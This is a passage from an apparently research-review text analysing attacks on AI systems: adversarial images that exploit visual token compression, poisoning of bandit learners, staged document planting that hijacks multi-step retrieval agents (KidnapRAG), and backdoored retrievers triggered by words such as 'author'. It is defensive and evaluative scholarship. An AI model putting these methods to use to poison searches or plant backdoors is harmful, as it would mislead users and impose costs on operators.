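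Qwen's 6.1% is odd, because a model that had only lost sight of the object should still get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. Either most of the tested questions had the same answer, or the attack did more than hide evidence. For LLaVA, at least, misranking seems to cause most of the accuracy loss. Without the part of the attack that scrambles the promoted regions, the relative loss was almost the same on POPE (58.8%, against 58.9% for the full attack) and somewhat smaller on TextVQA (62.4% against 71.0%).

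In four of the six rows, accuracy was lower after the ordinary attack on the full model than after CAA on the compressed one. An attacker with complete access who just wants wrong answers therefore doesn't need compression. Compression does let this attacker cause a failure that appears only in compressed mode. It can also weaken an attack that doesn't account for it. On MME, a third set of questions, the ordinary attack cut Qwen's accuracy to 20.5% without compression but only to 32.7% with it.

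### Attackers who do not know the compressor

A transfer version of CAA assumes a black-box attacker. It adds a border that covers about 30% of the patches and may contain any pattern, and slightly alters the rest of the image. When the attack was prepared on LLaVA and tested on Qwen, the full model lost 14% of its clean accuracy on POPE, while the compressed model, which kept 20% of its tokens, lost 53%. The border has more tokens than the compressed model keeps, so it can fill the entire selection. A random selection of the same size would have been about 30% border and 70% photograph.

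In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, a different group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), assumed a gray-box attacker who knows the vision encoder, which is often public, but not the compressor, the number of tokens it keeps or the language model. They first ran an existing attack on LLaVA with VisionZip and found that the tokens with the highest attention were also the most distorted, so compression kept the damaged tokens and discarded the cleaner ones. Their own attack, CAGE, therefore concentrates distortion on the tokens most likely to be kept across a range of plausible settings, which makes its goal closer to capture than to omission.

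In a preliminary test, matching the attack to the number of surviving tokens lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 44.4% with 16 tokens and from 55.7% to 50.7% with 192. Tests that ignore compression can therefore make a compressed model look more robust than it is. However, the same images might fail without compression, so the result doesn't show that compression caused the failures.

Two more papers from 2026 checked this by running each attacked image in both modes. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CAGE and CAA with a new attack, FATA. FATA lowers the encoder's attention to the important tokens while keeping their content intact, and it needs access only to the vision encoder. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy averaged over four sets of questions and, in the compressed rows, also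 over four compressors. All the attacks could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels.

| Tokens kept | No attack | CAGE | CAA | FATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 93.2 | 34.4 | 83.8 | 89.7 |
| 192 | 90.0 | 31.6 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| 64 | 83.0 | 25.7 | 77.8 | 73.7 |
| 16 | 57.6 | 20.0 | 53.7 | 41.9 |

The model fails on most images attacked with CAGE even when it keeps all 576 tokens, so compression can't be the main cause of those failures. FATA lowers the full model's score by 3.5 percentage points and the 16-token model's by nearly 16. But going from 576 tokens to 16 lowers the score by over 35 points even without an attack. In this test, CAA did slightly more harm to the full model than to the compressed one, the reverse of the original result. The much smaller pixel changes and the different compressors may explain that.

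Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, define a compression-specific failure as an attacked image that the full model still gets right and the compressed model gets wrong, counting only images that both got right before the attack. Their attack, CIRA, also needs only the vision encoder. It caused such failures in 20.35% of cases on average, rising from 12% with 192 tokens to 29% with 32, and made the full model fail in 6.92%. CAGE caused compression-specific failures in 5.92% of cases and made the full model fail in 50.20%. The two papers share five researchers, so they support each other less than independent studies would.

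An ablation by Yan and colleagues suggests that many of these failures need hardly any attack. They used a measure similar to Li and colleagues' and the smallest number of tokens that preserved at least 80% of clean accuracy. FATA made 22.1% of eligible images fail after compression. A version that only tried to keep the important features unchanged, without trying to lower their rank, still made 14.5% fail. This nearly harmless change therefore produced about two-thirds of FATA's failure rate. Compressed answers were already fragile at these settings, and deliberate misranking increased the failure rate further.

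Newer models also appear to be vulnerable. On Qwen3.5-9B, an adapted version of FATA lowered full-model accuracy only from 89.6% to 88.9%. When the model kept a ninth or an eighteenth of its tokens, depending on the task, the attack lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 48.5%.

### Would random pruning fail as badly?

Turning on compression removes information and makes what is removed depend on the image's content. As with GFNet's crops, separating these two effects would require a comparison with a fixed system that examines the same amount. Here, that would mean pruning the same attacked images at the same retention rate, either randomly or in a preset pattern. The attack papers appear not to include this test, although content-blind baselines are familiar in work on ordinary accuracy, where *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) compares compression with plain downsampling.

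A selector under attack could keep more or less of the evidence than a random draw would, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20 of a picture's 576 tokens cover a stop sign, and the model keeps 116. A random draw keeps about four of the 20 on average and misses all of them only about 1% of the time. A good selector keeps all 20 without an attack, but may keep none after a successful one. An omission attack therefore makes the selector worse than chance only if it pushes the kept share of the evidence below *k*/*n*, the same threshold that a planted item has to exceed. This calculation doesn't show whether four tokens are enough to recognise a stop sign.

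The test with the clean ranking comes closest, because it holds the noisy picture and the number of tokens constant and changes only whether the noise can affect the selection. Someone who controls the noise can't influence a ranking computed from the clean picture, just as they couldn't influence a preset subset. The large recovery in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the selection's dependence on content does real damage. However, the noise was random, and the clean ranking was much better than any preset subset could be. A deployed system also has no clean picture from which to compute the ranking.

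Li and colleagues ran another partial test. They took images on which an existing attack had caused a compression-specific failure and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for an equal number of dropped ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the failures, and swaps guided by the right answer corrected 42.0%. Using the right answer only to choose which dropped tokens to restore corrected 33.4%, and using it only to choose which kept tokens to remove corrected 28.0%. Both the missing evidence and the unhelpful tokens that replaced it therefore contributed to the failures. No real selector knows the right answer, so the guided figures are an upper range for what better selection could do. The random swaps changed only a small part of an attacked selection, so we can't infer from them how a wholly random selection would perform.

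### Pruning as a defence

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, and they do compare their selector with random pruning. They studied jailbreaks in which a picture helps to get a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the same request in text. They attribute these jailbreaks to some image tokens looking unlike anything the language model's safety training covered. Their method works at a middle layer of the model, where it drops the image tokens that receive the least attention from the later half of the question.

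On Qwen2.5-VL, the targeted method raised the average share of harmless answers over three sets of jailbreaks from 40.0% to 50.1%. Average pooling, which merges neighbouring tokens whatever they contain, gave 39.3%. On LLaVA-OneVision, the targeted method raised the share from 26.1% to 32.8%, but average pooling reached 31.9%, so most of the gain did not require selection. In a separate ablation, random pruning did worse than the targeted method but better than dropping the tokens with the most attention. Choosing tokens by content can evidently help a defender, at least on Qwen.

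Some of the gain may arise simply because the pruned model reads less of the harmful request and so complies with less of it. Many of these jailbreaks put the request in the picture, often as text, and Qwen's score on a text-reading benchmark fell from 861 to 753 with pruning. Poorer reading wouldn't obviously explain why outright refusals also became more common, rising from 20.4% to 33.7%.

The more serious limitation is that nobody in these tests attacked the ranking. The method scores tokens by attention, much as FastV does, and CAA shows that an attacker can manipulate such scores. Gu and colleagues did test perturbed images, but these came from a transfer attack built on an older Qwen model. The unpruned model already refused at least 90% of them, and pruning raised this to between 97% and 99%. If the set contained 104 images, as the percentages suggest, that is a gain of four to nine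 images. Their main experiments include no defence-aware attack. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) finds that attacks on vision-language models often depend on a small number of image tokens. Masking those tokens greatly reduced attack success, but this paper also doesn't test attackers who know about the masking, which it leaves to future work.

Li and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. The defence ranks the tokens in four copies of the picture, three of them shifted by seven pixels, and keeps those with the best average rank. Tokens promoted by an attack tend to lose their high rank when the picture moves, while real evidence tends to keep it. With VisionZip, the defence cut CIRA's rate of compression-specific failures from 18.22% to 3.39%. A defence-aware version of CIRA, built to work on all four copies at once, raised the rate to 12.70%. Without the defence,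 that version's rate was 17.04%, so the defence still prevented about a quarter of the failures.

### Why these failures are hard to diagnose

Suppose a user reports that a driving assistant said the road was clear when someone was crossing. An engineer runs the saved picture through the full model, which mentions the pedestrian, so the engineer may dismiss the report as a glitch. The CAA paper points out that some systems keep more or fewer tokens depending on the current load. The same picture could then produce the right answer at night and the wrong one at rush hour. Safety tests before release would also miss the problem if the testers used the full model.

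Tampering detectors offer limited help. Yan and colleagues tested three, each set to flag 5% of harmless images. One that checks whether the model's answer changes when the image is slightly altered caught 2.4% of FATA's images, fewer than the 5% or so that random flagging would catch. The best, which monitors activity throughout the model, caught 49.7%.

Running both modes and comparing the answers would expose a compression-specific failure, but it takes more compute than not compressing at all. It also raises many false alarms. On clean POPE pictures, LLaVA was 97.8% accurate without compression and 88.4% accurate with FastV, so the two modes must disagree on at least 9% of them. Recording which tokens the model kept for each answer takes less compute. An engineer could then rerun a disputed picture under the original settings and check whether the pedestrian was among the discarded parts.

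## Mathematical results on steering a learner that chooses its next measurement

An omission attack on a single picture corrupts one answer. In a system that keeps choosing what to measure based on earlier results, the error can last, because once the system stops sampling an option, it also stops collecting the readings that would reveal the mistake. Bandit theory models this feedback precisely enough to prove how much tampering it takes to mislead such a system.

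In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds. It observes a noisy reward for the option it picked and nothing about the others. Each option has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know. For example, a monitoring program might query one of several sensors each minute and score how useful the reading was.

Regret is the reward a learner loses by not always picking the best option:

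regret = *T* × (best average) − (expected sum of the averages of the options picked).

If two sensors average 0.6 and 0.5, a program that queries the worse one 100 times has a regret of 10. Three rules for picking matter here:

- Equal sampling picks every option equally often, in rotation or by a uniform random draw. This is fixed sensing.
- Epsilon-greedy picks the option with the highest average so far, except that with a small probability ε it explores by drawing an option at random. In the usual version, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number.
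- The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) picks the option with the highest value of (average so far) + 3σ√(log *t* / *N*), where σ measures the noise and *N* is the number of times the learner has picked that option.

The second term in UCB is a bonus for uncertainty. With σ = 0.1 in round 10,000, the bonus is 0.091 for an option the learner has picked 100 times and 0.009 for one it has picked 9,900 times. The bonus for an option the learner isn't picking rises with log *t*, so the learner returns to it, but less and less often.

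### Lowering the rewards of every other option

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which option the learner picks in each round and the reward it produces, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker doesn't know the options' true average rewards. The attacker wants the learner to pick a chosen target, which is not the best option, in almost every round. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the total size of the changes.

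The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. When the learner picks anything else, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's by a safety margin. Suppose the attacker adds an extra margin *m* against UCB. Jun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner picks each other option at most

*n* = 2 + (9σ²/*m*²) log *T*

times, and the attacker pays at most

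*n* × Σ(Δᵢ + *m*) + σ(*K* − 1)√(32*n* log(π²*Kn*²/3δ)).

The sum covers every option except the target, and Δᵢ is the amount by which option *i*'s true average exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. For a fixed *m*, the cost grows roughly as log *T*. The cost against epsilon-greedy also grows as log *T*.

In simulations with two options, an epsilon-greedy learner picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when under attack and in 6 without an attack. A UCB learner picked it in all but two of ten million rounds when under attack and in 156 without an attack.

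The attack requires little tampering because the attacker alters a result only when the learner picks something other than the target, and each alteration makes such picks rarer. The best option's true reward remains high, but the learner rarely tries it.

Raising the target's rewards works much less well. Each time the learner picks the target, it gets another true reading that the attacker has to falsify. Jun and colleagues note that the total change to the rewards therefore grows in proportion to *T*. This puts an attacker who can alter only one option's rewards in a weak position. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, let every option inflate its own rewards, with a total budget *B*. They proved that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, another common rule, keep regret to the order of *B* or *K* log *T*, whichever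 is larger. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) finds that for UCB to pick a poor option more than the order of log *T* times, the option's budget must grow in proportion to the number of picks.

This is almost the reverse of the tool-selection results, where self-promotion worked well. Those agents chose tools by their descriptions and did not learn from past results. If a selector scored tools by measured results, an attacker promoting a bad tool would have to keep faking good results. But the attacker would also have a reason to sabotage competitors' results. Click fraud already works this way. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe bots that repeatedly run searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and never click on it, to make it look unpopular.

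### Stronger attacks and more realistic attackers

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) later showed that the attacker needs less knowledge, giving an attack of logarithmic cost that works even when the attacker doesn't know which bandit algorithm the learner runs.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, lowered the total corruption needed to attack UCB below log *T*, to roughly √(log *T*), even if the attacker doesn't know *T* in advance, and proved that no attack can do much better. Against epsilon-greedy, Zuo showed that the total corruption must grow at least as fast as log *T*, because the random exploration rounds keep returning to the best option whatever the attacker has done, and the attacker has to falsify those readings too. So even a small amount of fixed sensing inside an adaptive learner increases the corruption needed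 for an attack.

Zuo's attack relies on very large changes, such as making an option look so bad early on that its bonus takes a very long time to catch up. This isn't possible if every reward must lie between 0 and 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that, under this limit, a total change of order log *T* is necessary and sufficient for a successful attack on UCB. After enough rounds, UCB will have picked every option at least log(*t*/2) times, whatever rewards it received.

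Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that few real attackers can rewrite every reward. They study an attacker who can only add a limited number of plausible fake records to the learner's history. This attacker can still steer several algorithms to the target in nearly all rounds, with total attack effort that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*.

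The attack cost may be much higher when the attacker must plant all the fake records before the learner starts. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) gives a cost of order *T*^(2/3)(log *T*)^(1/3) against UCB when the target's true reward is close to the lowest possible. The attacker can't push rivals' rewards below that minimum, so even in the lowest-cost attack, a substantial share of the cost must come from raising the target's apparent reward.

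An attacker must change the rewards more to steer a learner that explores more. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent chooses, has regret of order √*T*. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can steer such algorithms too, but that an attack designed to work on any algorithm with regret of order *T*^α must change the rewards by a total of at least that order. A learner with low regret seldom picks options that look bad, so an attacker seldom has to change a reward to make an option look bad.

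### The cost of misleading equal sampling

With equal sampling, no attack on the rewards can change what the learner samples. The attacker can still change which option looks best at the end. Each option has *T*/*K* readings, so raising the target's average by the gap Δ between it and the best option takes a total change of

Δ × *T*/*K*,

which grows in proportion to *T*. With two options, lowering the better one's average costs the same.

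The table shows the results for two sensors that average 0.6 and 0.5, with noise σ = 0.1. The equal-sampling column comes from the formula above and ignores noise. The UCB columns come from applying Jun and colleagues' theorem to the same numbers, with *m* = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee.

| Rounds | Cost against equal sampling | Cost against UCB, at most | Rounds in which UCB picks the worse sensor, at least |
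|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 36 | 9,915 |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 56 | 9,999,853 |

If the number of rounds grows a thousandfold, the tampering needed to mislead equal sampling also grows a thousandfold, but the bound on the tampering needed to mislead UCB grows by only about half.

The attack on UCB aims to control which sensor the program queries throughout, while the attack on equal sampling aims only to reverse the final ranking. But the attack on UCB also leaves the wrong sensor with the higher average, so the effort each attack takes can be compared for an attacker who cares only about the final ranking.

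The advantage also depends on having many rounds. With these numbers, the theorem's bound on the manipulation needed against UCB falls below the amount needed against equal sampling only after about 550 rounds. The bound therefore doesn't show that an attacker has any advantage against a camera that takes four or sixteen looks.

### What equal sampling gives up

With the same two sensors and no attacker, equal sampling queries the worse sensor half the time, so its regret is Δ*T*/2, or 500 over 10,000 rounds and 500,000 over ten million. These figures equal the total corruption an attacker would need to reverse the ranking. Without an attack, UCB's regret grows only as log *T*.

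With two options, a successful attack on UCB makes the learner lose about Δ*T* in reward, twice what it always loses under equal sampling. So if only lost reward matters, equal sampling is better only when the chance of a successful attack exceeds about one half. With twenty options, nineteen of them equally bad, that chance would have to exceed 95%.

Many sensing systems, however, take measurements to answer a question and gain nothing from the measurements themselves. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues study this case in *Best of both worlds* (2026), where the learner names the best option after *n* rounds. One of their examples is an agency that watches one suspect a week and decides at the end of the year whom to investigate. If the learner eliminates options early, a suspect could avoid further observation by behaving well for the first few months.

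They assume that an adversary fixes every reward in advance and cannot react to the learner. If the learner draws options uniformly at random, its probability of error is at most

*K* exp(−3*n*Δ²/28*K*),

where Δ is now the gap between the two best options' averages over the whole period. No learner can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. This is a theorem in favour of fixed sensing, although it doesn't cover falsified readings, because the "best" option is the one with the highest total after the adversary has set the rewards.

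Without an adversary, equal sampling among *K* options can need up to *K*/2 times as many rounds as a good adaptive learner, or ten times with twenty options. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can always get the best error rate both with and without an adversary. Their compromise learner picks the option currently ranked *k*th with probability proportional to 1/*k*. With twenty options, the one ranked last still has a 1.4% chance of being picked in each round, compared with 5% under equal sampling. The learner still concentrates on promising options, and its guarantee against the adversary weakens only by a factor of about log *K* in the number of rounds.

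### Learners that tolerate corruption

Lykouris and colleagues designed an adaptive learner for data that an attacker has partly corrupted. They start from a method that tries all the options in rotation and drops any that looks clearly worse than another. Corrupting about log *T* early rounds can make this method permanently drop the best option.

Their solution runs about log *T* copies of the method, called layers. Each round, one layer is chosen at random to act, with probability 2^(−*j*) for layer *j*. If the attacker's changes total 64, layer 6 receives a total change of about 1 on average, because it acts in one round out of 64, and that is too little to mislead it. The faster layers, which act more often, guide most of the early picks, but they must drop any option that a slower layer drops.

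Lykouris and colleagues' learner doesn't need the total corruption *C* as an input. Its regret grows in proportion to *C*, apart from logarithmic factors, and is of order (log *T*)² when *C* is zero. They also proved that any learner with logarithmic regret on clean data has regret proportional to *C* in some corrupted cases. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the bound to the order of *KC* + (log *T*)². As Rangi and colleagues point out, an attacker needs a budget proportional to *T* to force regret proportional to *T* on that learner, so the attack with a logarithmic budget no longer works.

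But these guarantees assume a weaker attacker, who has to choose each round's changes before the learner draws an option. To suppress the best option, this attacker must corrupt it in every round in which the learner might draw it, however unlikely that draw is. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the draw first, so it has to corrupt the best option only when the learner picks it. Rangi and colleagues prove that such an attacker can steer any learner whose regret on clean data is a power of log *T*, with expected total corruption of the same order. This result covers the corruption-tolerant learners above.

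A learner that resists the stronger attacker therefore has more regret on clean data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a regret bound of roughly √*T* + *C*, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The learner must know the attacker's budget *C*, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer guesses too low.

In vision, a printed patch corresponds to the weaker attacker, and a screen that changes with the observer's position to the stronger one.

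### Checking some of the rewards

A learner can also verify some rewards, for instance through a secure channel or an audit. Rangi and colleagues show that on the order of log *T* checks are enough to restore logarithmic regret, however much the attacker changes, and that fewer are not. In their simplest method, the learner verifies every reward until it is confident which option is best. It then always picks that option and ignores later rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence its choices.

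The number of checks for each inferior option is of order log *T*/Δ². With a gap of Δ = 0.1, this is about 900 checks for *T* = 10,000 rounds and 1,600 for ten million, before a constant factor. If the designer must cap the checks at *B* and the attacker has no limit, the worst-case regret is at least of order *T*√(*K*/*B*). Quadrupling *B* only halves this lower bound.

Verification works only if the check reveals the truth. A secure cable from a camera proves that nobody altered the picture on the way, but the picture may still show an adversarial patch. Checking a document would mean comparing its claims with an independent source.

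### When the environment reacts to earlier choices

Ordinary regret compares the loss from each pick with the loss another option would have given in that round, assuming the same history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison isn't meaningful when an opponent responds to the learner's earlier picks, because different picks would have led to a different history. They define policy regret as the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had picked the same option in every round and the opponent had responded to those picks.

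They then prove that for any learner there is an opponent who makes policy regret grow in proportion to *T*. The opponent chooses an option that the learner picks in the first round with probability *p*. If the learner picks it, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every loss is 0. The learner loses about *pT* on average, but would have lost nothing by starting with any other option and sticking to it. Ordinary regret is zero because all the options have the same loss in any given round.

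The theorem also applies to fixed sensing. Choosing between two options with equal probability gives *p* = ½ and a loss of about *T*/2. A preset order gives *p* = 1 for its first option and a loss of almost *T*. Adaptive and fixed systems both have a problem with an intruder who learns from a camera's first movement that someone is watching and stays away from then on.

Arora and colleagues also show that an adaptive learner can cope with a reactive opponent by switching picks less often, provided the opponent responds only to a limited number of recent picks. The learner repeats each pick for a long block of rounds, so most of the block reflects the opponent's response to that pick alone. It then updates only on the block's average. For bandits with *K* options, this keeps policy regret to the order of *T*^(2/3).

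### How closely real sensing resembles a bandit

The model fits systems that choose repeatedly among the same options and learn from the outcomes, such as a program that decides which sensors to trust or a search engine that reorders results according to clicks. An attacker can exploit the feedback in these systems, and reserving some rounds for random sampling is a simple partial defence.

It fits a single document search poorly, because a single decision produces no series of rewards to corrupt. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that change the rewards, attacks that change the context a learner sees before choosing, and attacks that change the action it takes. Planting a persuasive document is closest to changing the context, which the logarithmic bounds above don't cover. A search that takes several steps provides more reward feedback,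 though usually over only a few rounds.

A moving camera also uses past readings to choose its next view, but its options are related. In the bandits above, a reading from one option carries no information about the others, so the learner keeps misjudging a suppressed option until it samples that option again. Neighbouring viewpoints show much of the same object, so a camera that an attacker has steered away from one good view may still find the evidence in a neighbouring one.

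## Attacks on searches that run over several steps

A language model that retrieves documents can recover from a bad result by searching again. In multi-step retrieval, the model sends a query, reads the results, works out what is missing and writes another query, until it answers or reaches a limit. For example, if someone asks where a film's director was born, the model has to find the director's name before it can search for her birthplace. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, that a single search can't handle questions like this because the information needed later depends on what the model deduces earlier.

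In their formal description, the model keeps a working memory *M* that starts with the user's question. After each search, the system adds the retrieved documents *D*:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ *D*ₜ.

The model writes its next query from *M*ₜ₊₁. A planted document that appears in the first results can therefore influence every later query, even if the model never uses it in the answer.

This leads to two opposite predictions. More searches give the model more chances to find evidence that contradicts a planted document, but they also give the attacker more chances to lead the model on. Suppose that at each step, a search that is on track goes astray with probability *p*, and one that has gone astray returns with probability *r*. If *a* is the share of searches that are astray, the share after the next step is

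*a*′ = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*p*,

which eventually settles at *p*/(*p* + *r*). Let *p* be 0.1, and let half of all searches go astray at the first step. If *r* is 0.3, only 28% are astray at the fifth step. If *r* is 0.03, 61% are. Extra steps help a system that recovers easily, so an attacker has good reason to go after the recovery.

### Leading a search away in stages

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) has a category for attacks in which early documents steer later questions and queries. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *KidnapRAG* for a black-box attacker, who can publish documents that the system might find and can see whatever its public interface displays. On some services, that includes the search queries and part of the reasoning.

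The attacker plants three kinds of document. "Bait" documents match the queries the model is likely to send, and direct it to search next for something the attacker has invented. That search brings up the attacker's "chain-link" documents, which direct the model to further searches. The final document supplies the attacker's answer. Only the bait has to compete with genuine documents, because nobody else has published anything on the invented subject.

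In one test, the model had to determine whether two named plants are both orchids. Under two older attacks, it read the planted text, returned to the question and searched for the second plant. Under KidnapRAG, it searched for a famous quotation by a person who doesn't exist, followed up with several more searches and gave the attacker's answer.

Choi and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three question sets that require combining documents, with pools of about 48,000 to 5.2 million documents. They compared KidnapRAG with seven earlier black-box attacks on two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, with two language models each. For every attack, they planted five documents for each query the system was expected to send. Every attack aimed to make the system output the same harmful phrase. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of KidnapRAG and the best of the seven earlier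 attacks.

| System | HotpotQA, KidnapRAG | HotpotQA, best earlier | MuSiQue, KidnapRAG | MuSiQue, best earlier | 2WikiMultihopQA, KidnapRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 35 | 66 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 16 | 78 | 21 | 62 | 18 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 57 | 18 | 46 | 8 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23 | 9 | 53 | 7 | 39 | 10 |

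KidnapRAG did much better than the other attacks on three of the four systems. On Qwen, an older attack that makes the original task look finished did almost as well. The older attack appears only in the appendix, so the main results make KidnapRAG's staged approach look more necessary against Qwen than it was.

The comparison also favours KidnapRAG in two smaller ways. Its figures are for whichever of five chain lengths worked best on the test questions. It also uses five versions of each chain-link document and of the final one, apparently on top of the five documents per query, so the longest chain adds 25 more. The attacker can reuse these extra documents for every question. Neither advantage is likely to explain a lead of 40 points. With the chain fixed at three links, KidnapRAG still succeeded 19% to 78% of the time.

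The attacker doesn't need to see the system's reasoning either. When Choi and colleagues hid it, KidnapRAG succeeded 23% to 38% of the time on WebThinker, compared with at most 14% for the strongest earlier attacks. But all of these tests assume that the search engine indexes the planted documents, which a real attacker can't count on.

### How much protection repeated searching gives

Choi and colleagues also conclude that repeated searching makes a system more robust against simple poisoning. PoisonedRAG succeeded at most 10% of the time in their tests, compared with 17% to 60% with one document in the single-search tests by Lv and colleagues. In the orchid example, the model recovered by searching again.

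These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from searching repeatedly, because Choi and colleagues did not test a single-search system. PoisonedRAG is normally used to produce a plausible false answer, but here it had to produce a phrase unrelated to the question. A model might reject that phrase after a single search too.

PoisonedRAG also did more harm than its success rate suggests, because it lowered accuracy even though the repeated searches mostly kept the attacker from choosing the answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, QwQ output the attacker's phrase only 2% of the time, but the share of its responses containing the correct answer fell from 57% to 34%. DeepSeek's share fell from 58% to 35%.

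The best evidence that the sequence itself matters comes from a test in which the researchers merged the bait, the links and the final document into a single document. On Qwen and QwQ, the merged version succeeded 6% to 41% of the time, compared with 39% to 66% for the full sequence. Both versions contained the same material, so spreading it over several searches made the attack more effective.

When they left out the final document instead, the attacker's phrase never appeared, but Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68% to 24%. The complete attack lowered it to 20%. An attacker who only wants wrong answers can therefore cause most of the drop by misdirecting the search.

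A direct comparison would test a single-step and a multi-step system against the same attacker, using the same documents. Such comparisons are new. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares retrieval architectures under poisoning and cites no earlier evaluation of agentic, multi-agent or recursive architectures.

It is also unclear what "the same documents" should mean, because an attacker allowed five documents per query gets more of them when the system sends more queries. *FORGE* (2026) sets a limit on documents that is closer to what a real attacker would have. It studies agents that divide a research question into subtasks, and it prepares one set of five planted documents per question. The experiment adds up to five of them directly to the search results for each subtask, where they have to displace genuine documents to reach the model that writes the report. The set stays the same size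 however many subtasks there are, but each subtask gives the attacker another chance. Because the experiment inserts the documents itself, it does not test whether an attacker could get a search engine to find them.

### A tampered retriever over clean documents

All of these attackers had to plant something, but *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies one who leaves the documents alone and tampers with the retriever. Training a retriever is expensive, so organisations often download one from a public repository. The attacker supplies a version with a backdoor, which works normally until a trigger, such as the word "author", appears in the question. The victim then uses it to search their own trusted documents, with their own language model.

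This makes the selector a supply-chain entry point. A single-step retrieval system has the same entry point. Fixed sensing avoids it but still carries some supply-chain risk, because somebody could tamper with the language model.

Xu and colleagues tested two retrievers on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, using a 7-billion-parameter model that decides when to search. They scored answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's on a scale of 0 to 100.

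In the first attack, the trigger makes the tampered retriever skip the evidence and return passages of little relevance. This lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without the trigger, the tampered retriever's F1 stayed within 1.92 points of the original's, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary questions would probably not notice the tampering. The attack can also work without the attacker inserting the trigger. On 90 ordinary questions that happened to contain the trigger word "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

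The second attack makes searches return one chosen document whatever the model searches for. Xu and colleagues chose an existing article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results of every search, even though the model kept rewriting its queries. In some cases the article seems to have affected the answer. When asked for the name of the American president's helicopter, for example, the model answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the article.

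The backdoor lasts through all these searches partly because the retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query, so the trigger word is present every time. If the retriever received only the new query, the model might drop the trigger when it rewrote the question. Xu and colleagues don't report testing this, though the change would be easy to make.

Retraining the retriever on 27,500 clean examples did not remove the backdoor. At the best checkpoints, triggered questions still scored at least 23 points lower than clean ones. Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can make the backdoor harder to detect by adding a second, weaker backdoor and then training it away.

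### Cost as the attacker's goal

The third attack on the retriever is possible only because the model decides when to stop. Xu and colleagues trained the retriever to favour passages that usually lead to another search rather than an answer. They tested three strengths of the attack with no practical limit on searches. The table gives the average number of searches per question, the increase in final transcript length and the F1 score.

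| Strength | Question set | Searches, clean | Searches, triggered | Added length | F1, clean | F1, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HotpotQA | 2.15 | 2.50 | 13.5% | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Low | TriviaQA | 1.52 | 1.90 | 19.9% | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| Medium | HotpotQA | 2.20 | 3.28 | 35.3% | 55.7 | 28.7 |
| Medium | TriviaQA | 1.49 | 2.56 | 56.0% | 80.3 | 59.9 |
| High | HotpotQA | 2.23 | 3.97 | 81.1% | 54.8 | 25.9 |
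| High | TriviaQA | 1.52 | 2.85 | 86.8% | 80.8 | 56.9 |

At the highest strength, answers also took 80% longer on HotpotQA and 126% longer on TriviaQA. This attack could lose money even for a system that eventually answers correctly, and an attack success rate based only on wrong answers would not measure that loss.

The loss depends on how often the trigger occurs. "Author" appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA's questions. If a trigger that rare set off the strongest version, the total number of searches would rise by only about 0.7%. To run up the operator's bill, an attacker would have to send many triggered questions or choose a more common word. "How", which Xu and colleagues used as a trigger in the first attack, would cost the operator much more.

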